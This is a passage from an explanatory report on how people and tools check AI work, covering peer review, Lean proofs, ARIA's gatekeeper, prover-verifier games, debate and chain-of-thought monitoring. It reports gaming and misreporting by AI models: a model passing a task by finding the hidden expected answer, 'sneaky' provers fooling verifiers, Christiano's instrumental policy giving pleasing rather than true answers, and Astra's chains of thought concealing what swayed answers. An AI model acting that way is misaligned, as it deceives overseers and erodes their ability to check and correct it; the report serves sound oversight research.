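Limiting how much and how fast the AI can write may help. The AI normally wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An organisation could impose the same limit on an AI that answers reviewers' questions, although the experiment showed only that people were less persuaded, not that they judged the claims more accurately. The AI's effect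 on opinions also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that would do little to help a reviewer, whose approval takes effect at once.

### Experts who turned the work down

Reviewers who know a subject well can do much better. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central research questions of two unpublished, human-written papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models take on and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was trained on. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, web access and thousands of dollars for computing. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' work.

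The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help and the papers reported real experiments, but the reviewers faulted the reasoning. One agent had tested a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". The other agent had picked its main examples by hand without a good reason.

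This is encouraging, but two rejections cannot establish a high d. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on the same questions, so they might have preferred their own approach. Both papers were also plainly poor. The agents had not hidden this, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had misrepresented their experiments or data. The programs in the study by Wen and colleagues were a harder test because training had made their mistakes more convincing. Since neither paper was good, the exercise provides no evidence about f.

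Expert reviewers usually have much less time and relevant knowledge than the authors who reviewed the agents' work. Those authors had all the background they needed, and a thorough review still took them days. Conferences struggle to find reviewers who know each paper's subject, and those they find may have only a few hours. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run the process again.

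### What helps reviewers catch more

More time probably raises d, but none of these experiments varied the time allowed. Wen and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. Their correct answers to the questions about passages came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people were able to answer them. Programs had to pass 34 tests on average to count as correct, whereas reviewers in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests per program and could have written more with more time.

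Paying reviewers more for correct verdicts did not keep them accurate. For answers about passages, the researchers paid $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one, and d still fell to 30 or 35 per cent after training. A bonus can make people try harder without giving them knowledge they lack. However, everyone received the same offer, so nobody knows how the reviewers would have done without the bonus.

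Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people better than general training in AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with incorrect AI output, and that people defer more when an output is hard to check. The doctors in Pakistan had all taken the 20-hour course in AI, and many still made mistakes.

An AI critic, a second system that looks for faults in the work, can also help because, as Leike argued, it is easier to confirm a reported fault than to find one. The clearest measured gain comes from court papers. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can rule against them by default, but it should first check that the claim is in order. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked debt claims both alone and with an AI assistant that supplied citations. The assistant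 raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88 to 94 per cent, which removed nearly half of their errors. For serious faults that should lead a court to reject a case, the share of invalid cases they correctly rejected (d in the formula) rose by 9 points, and the share of valid cases they wrongly rejected (f) fell by 9 points.

That task suits an assistant, because a person can check the cited page to see whether the debtor's address matches. A medical diagnosis is harder to confirm. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested simpler aids with 72 doctors, who received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a score with a green-to-red traffic light, based on ratings from three other kinds of model.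 These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial gave both aids together, so the traffic light may account for only part of the difference.

Scientists have mixed opinions of AI reviews of research papers. At AAAI-26, another large AI conference, organisers added AI reviews to the human ones and asked participants about them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine measures of quality, but thought them more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Nearly half (49.4 per cent) agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, while 14 per cent disagreed. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists examined AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One of them noted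 that only one reviewer, an AI, had flagged that a paper described a device as uncoated in one place and coated in another.

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied also had AI critics, which raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the critics listed the fatal faults among many small complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. One agent's own reviewing system rejected every draft through about fifteen rounds of revision. All the drafts were poor, so nobody can tell whether the system recognised bad research or would have rejected good research too, in which case it would be useless despite its perfect d.

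Adding a critic or a second reviewer helps most when the two make different mistakes. Suppose two doctors must both approve each discharge letter, and each alone catches 40 per cent of the bad ones and rejects 5 per cent of the good ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 64 per cent of the bad letters, and the share of sent letters that are wrong falls from 6.6 per cent with one doctor to 4.2 per cent with two. They also reject almost 10 per cent of the good letters. If the same smooth wording fools them both, the second doctor catches nothing that the first missed. An AI critic built on the same model as the AI that wrote the letters may well have the same blind spots. This is a good reason to get second opinions from different families of model, as the traffic-light trial did.

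## How far can machine-checked proofs extend the limit?

If an AI can supply a formal proof that its output is correct, a program can check the proof, and people can accept work that is too long or difficult for them to read. Unlike human reviewers, the program won't run short of time or be misled by confident prose. This would widen the range of tasks for which people can safely use AI, provided somebody can state precisely what must be proved.

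### How Lean checks a proof nobody has read

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first defines an even number as one that equals 2 times some whole number. The proof then takes two even numbers, 2k and 2m, and shows that their sum equals 2(k + m), which meets the definition because k + m is a whole number. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms or earlier theorems by one of a short list of permitted rules.

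A small part of Lean called the kernel makes the final check. An AI can work by trial and error and produce thousands of lines that no one understands, but the kernel will still reject the result if any step doesn't follow. People therefore have to trust the kernel and the computer that runs it, but not the AI.

A proof is also harder to cheat on than a set of tests, as David Dalrymple, who then ran a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), points out in the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). GPT-5.6 Sol passed one of METR's tasks by finding the hidden expected answer, but a proof has no such answer to find.

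A few loopholes remain, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists the main ones. An AI could add an axiom that assumes what it was supposed to prove, or leave a gap with the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a statement without a proof. These are easy to catch, because one command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. Checking whether the statement in Lean means what people think it means is much harder, and no command can do it. The makers of Lean therefore have people review each new problem before it goes on their public leaderboard for AI systems, while a program checks the solutions.

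### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose the engineers who build the insulin pump want a proof that it never delivers more than 30 units a day. They ask the AI to prove that "30 minus the amount delivered is never negative", using Lean's natural numbers. These start at 0, so Lean defines 30 − 45 as 0. The statement is then true of every possible program, including one that delivers ten times the limit. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the proof puts no limit on the dose.

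Trust therefore moves from the proof to the specification, the precise statement of what the output must do. This usually helps, because a specification tends to be far shorter than the program it describes. But somebody still has to read the specification, and a doctor would probably approve the line above unless she knew how Lean handles subtraction.

A real but milder mismatch occurred in mathematics in 2026. In September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, and the model's answer was that it can break down in finite time. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. OpenAI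 published a paper and a proof in Lean.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written proof with the Lean version and shows that they don't match. In one place, the written proof bounds a function and its derivatives using four further derivatives of another function, while the Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. In another, both an estimate and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but not in the way the written proof describes, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. So the main result seems safe, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written proof can't assume that Lean has checked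 it.

In a smaller example, Bastounis and colleagues wrote a flawed proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to turn their argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took Lean's acceptance of that proof to mean that the original argument was correct would have been mistaken.

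The paper also proves that faithfully translating mathematical prose into a formal language is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program halts. This is less limiting in practice than it sounds, because the result concerns the hardest cases and people can choose to write plainly. They can also write the formal statement themselves before the AI starts work, so nobody has to translate prose afterwards.

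Stating a problem in Lean takes effort too. Volunteers maintain a website of more than 1,100 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which have become popular targets for AI. *Formalization of Erdős problems*, written some time after August 2025, counted about 240 with a statement in Lean and 17 with a solution in Lean. The numbers have probably risen since, but at that point little more than a fifth of the problems had a formal statement for an AI to work on.

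### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that most of the published results each took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean. OpenAI called the collection raw research data and warned that some of the other results might have faults.

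Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and that two more depended on it. OpenAI withdrew all three within a day and revised 14 others, in one case only to correct an outdated citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected people would find more errors. Accounts differ on who found the first one. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that it found the problem in an internal audit.

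People had only had a day to look for errors, so the 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts, 2.4 per cent of the collection, are a poor guide to the error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects that most of the results are correct or fixable but that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof, which make up more than half of the total.

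Mathematicians have also struggled to read the manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as AI slop, and Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the one about a favourite problem. A Lean proof is especially valuable for manuscripts like these because it can establish that a theorem is true even if no one can follow the paper, as long as the Lean statement matches the theorem.

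Without a machine-checked proof, mathematicians have to check the argument by reading it. Later in October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of modern physics, rests on sound mathematics. Hindustan Times reports that the proof runs to 1,147 pages and that OpenAI is keeping it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, other mathematicians can't check the argument or the exact statement it is meant to prove.

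### From theorems to actions

Unlike a theorem, a patient or a power grid must be described mathematically before people can prove anything about it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of systems built from three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of Dalrymple's ARIA programme, turns these parts into a gatekeeper. The insulin pump example, with invented numbers, shows how a gatekeeper would work.

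The engineers begin with the *world model*, which describes what the pump's doses do. Suppose the body clears a fifth of its active insulin every hour. If x is the amount of active insulin now and u is the next hourly dose, then

amount an hour later = 0.8x + u

An AI could help write the model, but people must audit it because everything else depends on it. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution.

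The engineers then write the *specification*. They might require that active insulin never exceed 5 units. They should also require that the pump treat the patient's diabetes, since a pump that never delivers insulin would meet the safety condition.

The AI then writes the program that controls the pump and supplies a *proof certificate*, the evidence that the program meets the specification. Suppose the program never gives more than 1 unit an hour, and the patient starts with no active insulin. If there are at most 5 units in the body now, there will be at most 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5 units an hour later. The amount therefore never rises above 5 units.

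The *verifier* is a simple program that checks this reasoning and confirms that the control program keeps to 1 unit an hour. Dalrymple wants engineers to prove the verifier itself correct. If the check succeeds, the gatekeeper *releases* the control program to run the pump. If the check fails, the AI can revise its work and try again, but the control program doesn't run the pump until it passes.

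Where chance plays a part, the guarantee can take the form of a limit on the probability of harm:

P(harm, starting from C) ≤ p for every C in I

Here C is one set of starting conditions, I is the collection of all plausible ones, which may be infinite, and p is the risk people have decided to accept. Ordinary safety testing offers no such guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

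### Why the certificate is cheap to check

In the pump example, the certificate is essentially the number 5. Checking it takes one line of arithmetic, yet that line covers every permitted sequence of doses. The verifier can reject a bad certificate with the same one-line check. If the AI had offered 4, the verifier would have found that 0.8 × 4 + 1 = 4.2, which exceeds 4.

Finding the number 5 was easy because the pump model has only one quantity. A power grid has many, and its controller may be a neural network. Engineers could look for a barrier function, a formula that is zero or less in every permitted starting state and greater than zero in every dangerous one. If no step can take it from zero or less to more than zero, the system can never reach a dangerous state. For the pump, x − 5 is such a function. Finding one for a whole grid by hand may be hopeless, but an AI can train another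 neural network to act as one.

Nora Ammann, who has taken over from Dalrymple as programme director, makes this division of labour central to her plans. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new version of the thesis published in May 2026, she describes certificates that take far less work to check than to find. The AI does the searching, and the checker stays small enough to trust. People benefit from this difference in work, as they do with factoring.

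But the verifier can reject good programs. If the AI fails to find a certificate, that doesn't show the program is dangerous, because the AI may have missed one. In the terms used for human reviewers, a sound verifier catches every program that breaks the specification (d is 100 per cent), but it may reject a large share of the good ones (a high f).

### ARIA changes course

ARIA originally meant to demonstrate a complete gatekeeper in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, and to pay for specialised AI models that could do the modelling and proving. In November 2025 it dropped the specialised models. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's announcement that general models had improved faster than he expected, so they would probably acquire most of the necessary skills without his help. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for fine-tuning to tools that general models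 would use. Ammann says ARIA also changed direction because countries have become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time.

The programme, due to end in late 2027, is now building an open-source toolkit. It includes a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes and chance. It also includes a database in which many AI agents can work at once, and which stores a theorem only if the checker accepts its proof. ARIA is also funding ways for people to inspect specifications, for example with software that points out hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Ammann expects this to matter more as AI takes over the proving, because people will still have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. Another strand concerns who should decide how much risk is acceptable, which cannot be settled by proof.

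ARIA's first applications will be in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's favoured test case in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the open internet.

Verified software has a good record on real machines. Ammann points to HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA that used formally verified components such as seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system). These components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on machines including a crewed helicopter.

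But the seL4 team needed about 20 person-years, including time spent building tools, to verify roughly 8,700 lines of code. AI now writes software much faster than that team could verify it. In a test that Ammann cites, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Verifying 16,000 lines at seL4's pace would take about 37 person-years, though the comparison is rough because an operating system is harder to verify than many other programs. ARIA is betting that AI will do most of the proving too. It is encouraging that OpenAI's model formalised its Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. But unlike a theorem, software keeps changing after it is verified, and engineers have to repair the proofs each time.

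### When the patient differs from the model

Suppose the pump's next patient has failing kidneys and clears only a tenth of the active insulin each hour. Starting from 5 units, a full dose brings the amount to 0.9 × 5 + 1 = 5.5, which is over the limit. If the pump keeps giving full doses, the amount climbs towards 10 units, twice what the specification allows. The proof is still valid, but it assumes a patient who clears a fifth. The verifier can't detect this because it checks the program only against the model.

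Proofs are about models of the world, and Andrew Dickson objected to formal guarantees in 2024 on the grounds that no adequate model exists for biology or society. Kidney failure is a comparatively easy case because doctors know about it and can measure it. Proving that a new microbe won't upset an ecosystem, or that an economic policy won't lead to a war, would require equations that nobody has.

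More cautious assumptions in the model help, but they can make the treatment less effective. If the engineers assumed only that every patient clears at least a tenth of the insulin each hour, the largest safe dose would fall to half a unit, since 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5. That might be too little for most patients. The less people know about a system, the more performance they must give up for the same guarantee.

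Errors in the world model may also be more dangerous when the AI is capable. The model is another proxy, so an AI that searches hard for the best plan may choose one that looks good only because the model is wrong.

Harm and causation are also hard to formalise, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, though they cite theoretical proposals for both. ARIA now claims less about what a proof could show in the hardest fields. In its 2024 thesis, it set out to challenge the claim that nobody can formally specify what makes a system safe in the real world, and it listed epidemics among the systems to model. Ammann still wants to model epidemics, but writes that in fields such as epidemiology, climate science and macroeconomics the aim may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". A proof of consistency would usefully show that the parts of an epidemic model don't contradict one another,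 but the model's predictions could still be wrong.

Supporters of formal methods can accept most of this and reply that partial guarantees are still worth having. Software suits proof unusually well because engineers design computers to follow exact rules, so a model of a program can be very close to the real thing. A proof still rests on assumptions, for instance that the hardware works as described and that the proof is about the program installed, which Ammann lists among the unsolved problems. But a verified firewall could block whole classes of attack on a waterworks without anyone modeling the town it supplies, though it wouldn't stop an employee from giving away a password.

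Physical engineering also offers some encouragement. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Engineers didn't need a model of everything, only one that was good enough for steel, stone and traffic. But they also had many collapsed bridges to learn from, and no one would choose to learn from repeated failures of very powerful AI.

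Engineers can also watch for signs that the model is wrong. Ammann plans monitors that compare measurements with the model while the system runs, along with simpler backup controllers that can take over. If a patient's blood glucose fell faster than the model allows, the monitor could stop the pump and sound an alarm. This works only when the first sign of trouble comes early enough to act on, so it would not prevent a harm that stays undetectable until it is complete.

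Christiano's particle accelerator falls between the firewall and the ecosystem. Physicists have good equations for magnets and beams, so an AI might well be able to prove that its design keeps the beam inside the pipe. If the design depended on new physics, the proof would have to assume that physics, and people would need experiments to test it. The proof would rule out an unwanted extra function only if somebody had thought to prohibit it in the specification.

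## Can an AI explain its work well enough for people to check it?

Most work has no specification exact enough for a proof, so an AI would have to justify its work in ordinary language. A client might ask why an AI lawyer recommends settling a case, and a physicist might ask why a particle accelerator needs an extra ring of magnets. They could read the answers without learning Lean, but no proof checker would reject a false step. Developers also have to train the AI to give such explanations, and they can reward only the ones that pass the checks people have.

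### The most believable answer

Christiano warned that this kind of training may produce a model that gives the answer people find most believable, whether or not it is true. He imagined a model, M, that predicts what a woman called Alice will say and do. Developers can check these predictions by waiting to see what she does. M probably needs an internal picture of what she is thinking to predict her well, but its training doesn't teach it to put that picture into words.

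The developers would like to turn M into another model, M\*, which uses the same knowledge to tell them what Alice is thinking. They can't look inside her head to grade its answers. They can, however, reward correct answers to the questions they can check, and plausible, consistent answers to the rest. M\* would do well under this scheme, but so would a model that Christiano labelled BAD. If L(x, y) is the penalty the developers give for answering question x with y, then

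BAD(x) = the answer y that makes L(x, y) smallest

In effect, BAD gives the reply that will please the trainers most, which Christiano called the instrumental policy. When the trainers can check the facts, that reply is the true one, so BAD passes their tests. But suppose Alice hates her new job and tells everyone she loves it. M\* would report that she is unhappy, while BAD would report that she is happy, because trainers who had just heard her praise the job might mark the true answer as wrong.

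Even if the trainers never made such a mistake, M\* and BAD would earn the same score, and the developers would have little control over which one they got. BAD may also be easier to learn. M\* has to learn a new way to put its picture of Alice's mind into words, whereas BAD can predict the trainers using M's existing ability to predict people. Weak models predict the trainers badly, so the danger grows as models become more capable.

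This argument is about what training could favour and doesn't show what it does in practice. Wen and colleagues found that people caught fewer of the models' mistakes after training, which fits the argument but doesn't show that the models had the right answer and gave a more convincing one instead. Developers might also hope that a model trained to answer truthfully when people can check will keep doing so when they can't. Christiano thought most ways of encouraging this looked brittle, but he was slightly more hopeful about using each model to help check a successor that is only a little more advanced.

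Even an honest explanation can be useless for checking an AI's work. A programmer who senses that some code will be hard to maintain may have little evidence for this except that such hunches have usually been right. An AI's best judgements could rest on many such hunches.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train a model to explain itself without rewarding it for false explanations. A strong model, the prover, solved school maths problems and wrote out its working. A weak model, the verifier, trained with about a thousandth of the compute, read the working and scored how likely each solution was to be right.

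The researchers told the prover to play one of two roles. It was rewarded most for convincing the verifier with a correct solution in the helpful role, and with an incorrect solution in the sneaky role. The verifier was rewarded for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including those that had fooled previous verifiers, so the sneaky prover had to find new tricks.

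OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), shows how the sneaky solutions changed between rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from the first round correctly found that Shawna is 9, but then multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. A reader who checked only the arithmetic would have accepted the third-round solution, which did every multiplication correctly but made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, and so gave her father's age as 75.

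The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. They had also trained a comparison model only to get correct answers. That model became much more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its working eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging its solutions as when judging those of less heavily trained models. After the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the model it started from, even though the prover solved many more problems.

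However, the game achieved only half the gain in accuracy from training for correct answers alone. This loss is called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts it at about 20 percentage points. The prover solved 60 per cent of the problems after the game, compared with 80 per cent for the model trained only for correctness.

Kirchner and colleagues found, to their surprise, that solutions a weak model could check were also easier for people to check. This is a hopeful sign, because developers can run a weak model millions of times but can't have people check that many solutions. However, the experiment covered only school maths, and the researchers needed the correct answers to assign rewards. A developer who wants justifications for legal advice has no such answer key, and would have to hope that a model trained to explain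 maths clearly would also explain legal advice clearly.

The relative size of the two models also mattered. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool from round to round, perhaps because the prover could too easily imitate its mistakes. Better settings might have fixed both problems. If not, the method would work only while the checker is neither too close to the prover in capability nor too far behind it.

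Part of the legibility tax may arise because the prover had to use the same text to find the answer and to convince the verifier. Kim and Lee split these tasks between two models, a solver and a translator. They trained the solver only to get correct answers. The translator then rewrote each solution in a form that a small verifier could check, while keeping the solver's answer. On a test set of 1,024 problems, the solver got 57.0 per cent right and the translated solutions got 56.9 per cent right. Their version of the ordinary game reached 22.3 per cent.

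That comparison probably favors the translator, because the prover in the ordinary game could not reason before writing its solution. The models were also small and old, and Kim and Lee tested no human readers, so it is unknown whether the translations are easier for people to check. The method also still needs an answer key, because the translator lost reward during training for making a wrong answer look especially convincing, and the researchers had to know which answers were wrong to apply that penalty.

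### Two debaters and a small question

In an AI debate, one model proposes an answer, another attacks it, and a weaker judge decides who has won. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a large software change. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder defends the function step by step. The critic disputes a step that calls a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the installed version doesn't match the documentation. The judge now only has to find out which version is installed.

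Irving and others proved in 2018 that a judge with limited computing power can correctly settle problems far beyond its own ability by watching two powerful debaters break them into smaller and smaller parts. If a claim is false, at least one of the parts it rests on must be false, and an honest critic can point to that part at every level. An argument that splits into ten parts at each of six levels has a million statements at the bottom, and the judge checks only one of them.

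The proof assumes that the critic can always find the false part. A dishonest debater can prevent this with an obfuscated argument, which breaks an easy question into extremely hard parts. Suppose the debater supports a false conclusion with 100 statements, each claiming that a different 1,000-digit number has no factor ending in 7. The critic knows that the conclusion is wrong, so at least one statement must be false, but finding it could require factoring enormous numbers. To the judge, the critic appears to have lost the argument. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose naturally in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

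One earlier solution made the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can judge, which gives up most of the savings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change the debaters' tasks in prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, states how probable each part is, without having to find the false one. Alice must then choose a part and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If neither can locate an error, Bob wins. In the example with 100 numbers, Bob could give the statements modest probabilities, and Alice couldn't show that any of them was wrong without doing the factoring herself.

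The paper proves that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, with computing effort comparable to hers. But he can also defeat some honest arguments. Suppose a correct argument needs 100 independent statements all to be true. If Bob gives each statement a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, the whole argument has a 90 per cent chance of holding, but this falls to 37 per cent if he gives each one 99 per cent. To defend the argument, Alice would have to prove an error of less than one percentage point in his estimates.

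For this reason, the guarantee for an honest Alice covers only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't change when the probabilities change slightly. A program backed by many overlapping tests could meet this condition because no single test is decisive. If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which introduced an error into the main theorem. Three of the paper's six authors found the mistake, and the July 2026 version includes their correction.

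Debate would have problems even if the honest side always won. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debate transcript can reveal information people would not want disclosed, even when the debaters are honest and keep to the task. Christiano doubted that debate alone could deal with inaccessible information, because some of what a model knows might never appear in the arguments.

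### When the judge falls further behind

Theorems about debate describe ideal players, and experiments with real ones have given mixed results. Kirchner and colleagues mention two studies with human judges. In the first, from 2022, debates between people did not make time-limited judges more accurate. In the second, from 2023, judges did better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Most of the experiments they review use questions about a short story, with debaters who support their case mainly by quoting the text. These experiments test a judge who has less information than the debaters, which is different from testing a judge who is less capable.

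*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examined differences in capability directly, using Elo ratings, as in chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven. Language models played four games in which a "Guard" tries to keep a "Houdini" in check. In debate, the Guard is the judge. In the other three games, the Guard looks for a hidden flaw in a program, tries to identify the secret killer in the party game Mafia, or tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company.

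The researchers used the results to estimate how well *nested oversight* would work. Under this plan, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The chain works only if every link holds, so three links that each had a 90 per cent chance of holding would give a 73 per cent chance overall. For an overall gap of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of links, the estimated chance of success was 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for the hidden flaw and 9.4 per cent for the escape. The chances were lower still for overseeing stronger systems.

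Debate did best by a wide margin, but a judge who chose between the two sides at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, on a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges were right more often, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Two other sets gave similar results, and a fourth showed little change. Engels and colleagues assumed that the debaters really oppose each other, but acknowledge that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. The models they tested are also far weaker than those of late 2026, so nobody knows whether the same trend holds today.

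### Reading the reasoning before the answer

Many models already write something like a justification before answering, called a chain of thought, which is a series of reasoning steps in ordinary language. Developers can reward only the final answer, so that training puts less pressure on the steps to be persuasive. Kirchner and colleagues worried that rewarding a model for a readable chain of thought might teach it to hide its intentions, which is another reason to have a separate translator do the explaining.

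People still need to know whether the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it shows what actually led to the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested this with a second model, called a monitor, that tries to work out what the first model did. In some tests, researchers added a hint to a question and asked the monitor whether the hint had changed the answer. In others, they asked it to spot cheating on a programming task.

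In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Longer chains were generally easier to monitor. But in one test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the chains revealed very little. OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions about what they had just done, and the reasoning they wrote before replying helped the monitor more than the replies did. That fits Christiano's worry that training can make a model's answers to people less candid. However, OpenAI was mostly testing its own models and called these results preliminary.

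A smaller model that reasons at length can come close to the ability of a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier for people to monitor, but it uses more computing power. OpenAI calls this sacrifice a monitorability tax. It gives developers a reason to leave some of the reasoning unwritten. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* had already warned in 2025 that heavier training on outcomes could make the reasoning less readable, and that new designs might let models reason without words.

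Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*, reports that OpenAI used a design called recurrent depth for part of its GPT-6 Astra model. The design passes information through the same block of the network several times without writing any text in between. According to Kahn, studies have found that such models can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the technique so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. Several critics worried less about Astra than about other developers taking the idea further.

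When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the evidence came from tests where researchers told Astra to evade its monitors. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) found a decline under ordinary conditions too. Astra wrote shorter chains of thought that often left out the evidence a monitor needed, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers compared longer chains of the same length from both models.

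It remained on two tests. One of them added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them. A doctor could check every step of that reasoning, find it sensible, and still not learn what had swayed the answer. Astra's final answers on this test acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than its predecessor's had, so the explanation people saw had improved even though the chain of thought had become less informative.

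OpenAI adds that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions, but poorer monitoring makes any bad behaviour harder to detect. Recurrent depth may not be why monitoring got worse. OpenAI is fairly confident that the new architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain of thought, and found that this control rose along with the ability to act or answer without written reasoning. If that ability keeps growing, models may leave less reasoning for people to read, even on tasks that people find hard.

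### When an explanation helps

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations help people only when they make an AI's answer easier to verify. Suppose an AI tells a traveller that the 9.40 train will get her to Lyon by noon, and explains that it compared every route and chose the fastest. This may be a faithful account of how it found the train, but it doesn't help her check the arrival time. A link to the right page of the timetable would, even if the AI never used that page.

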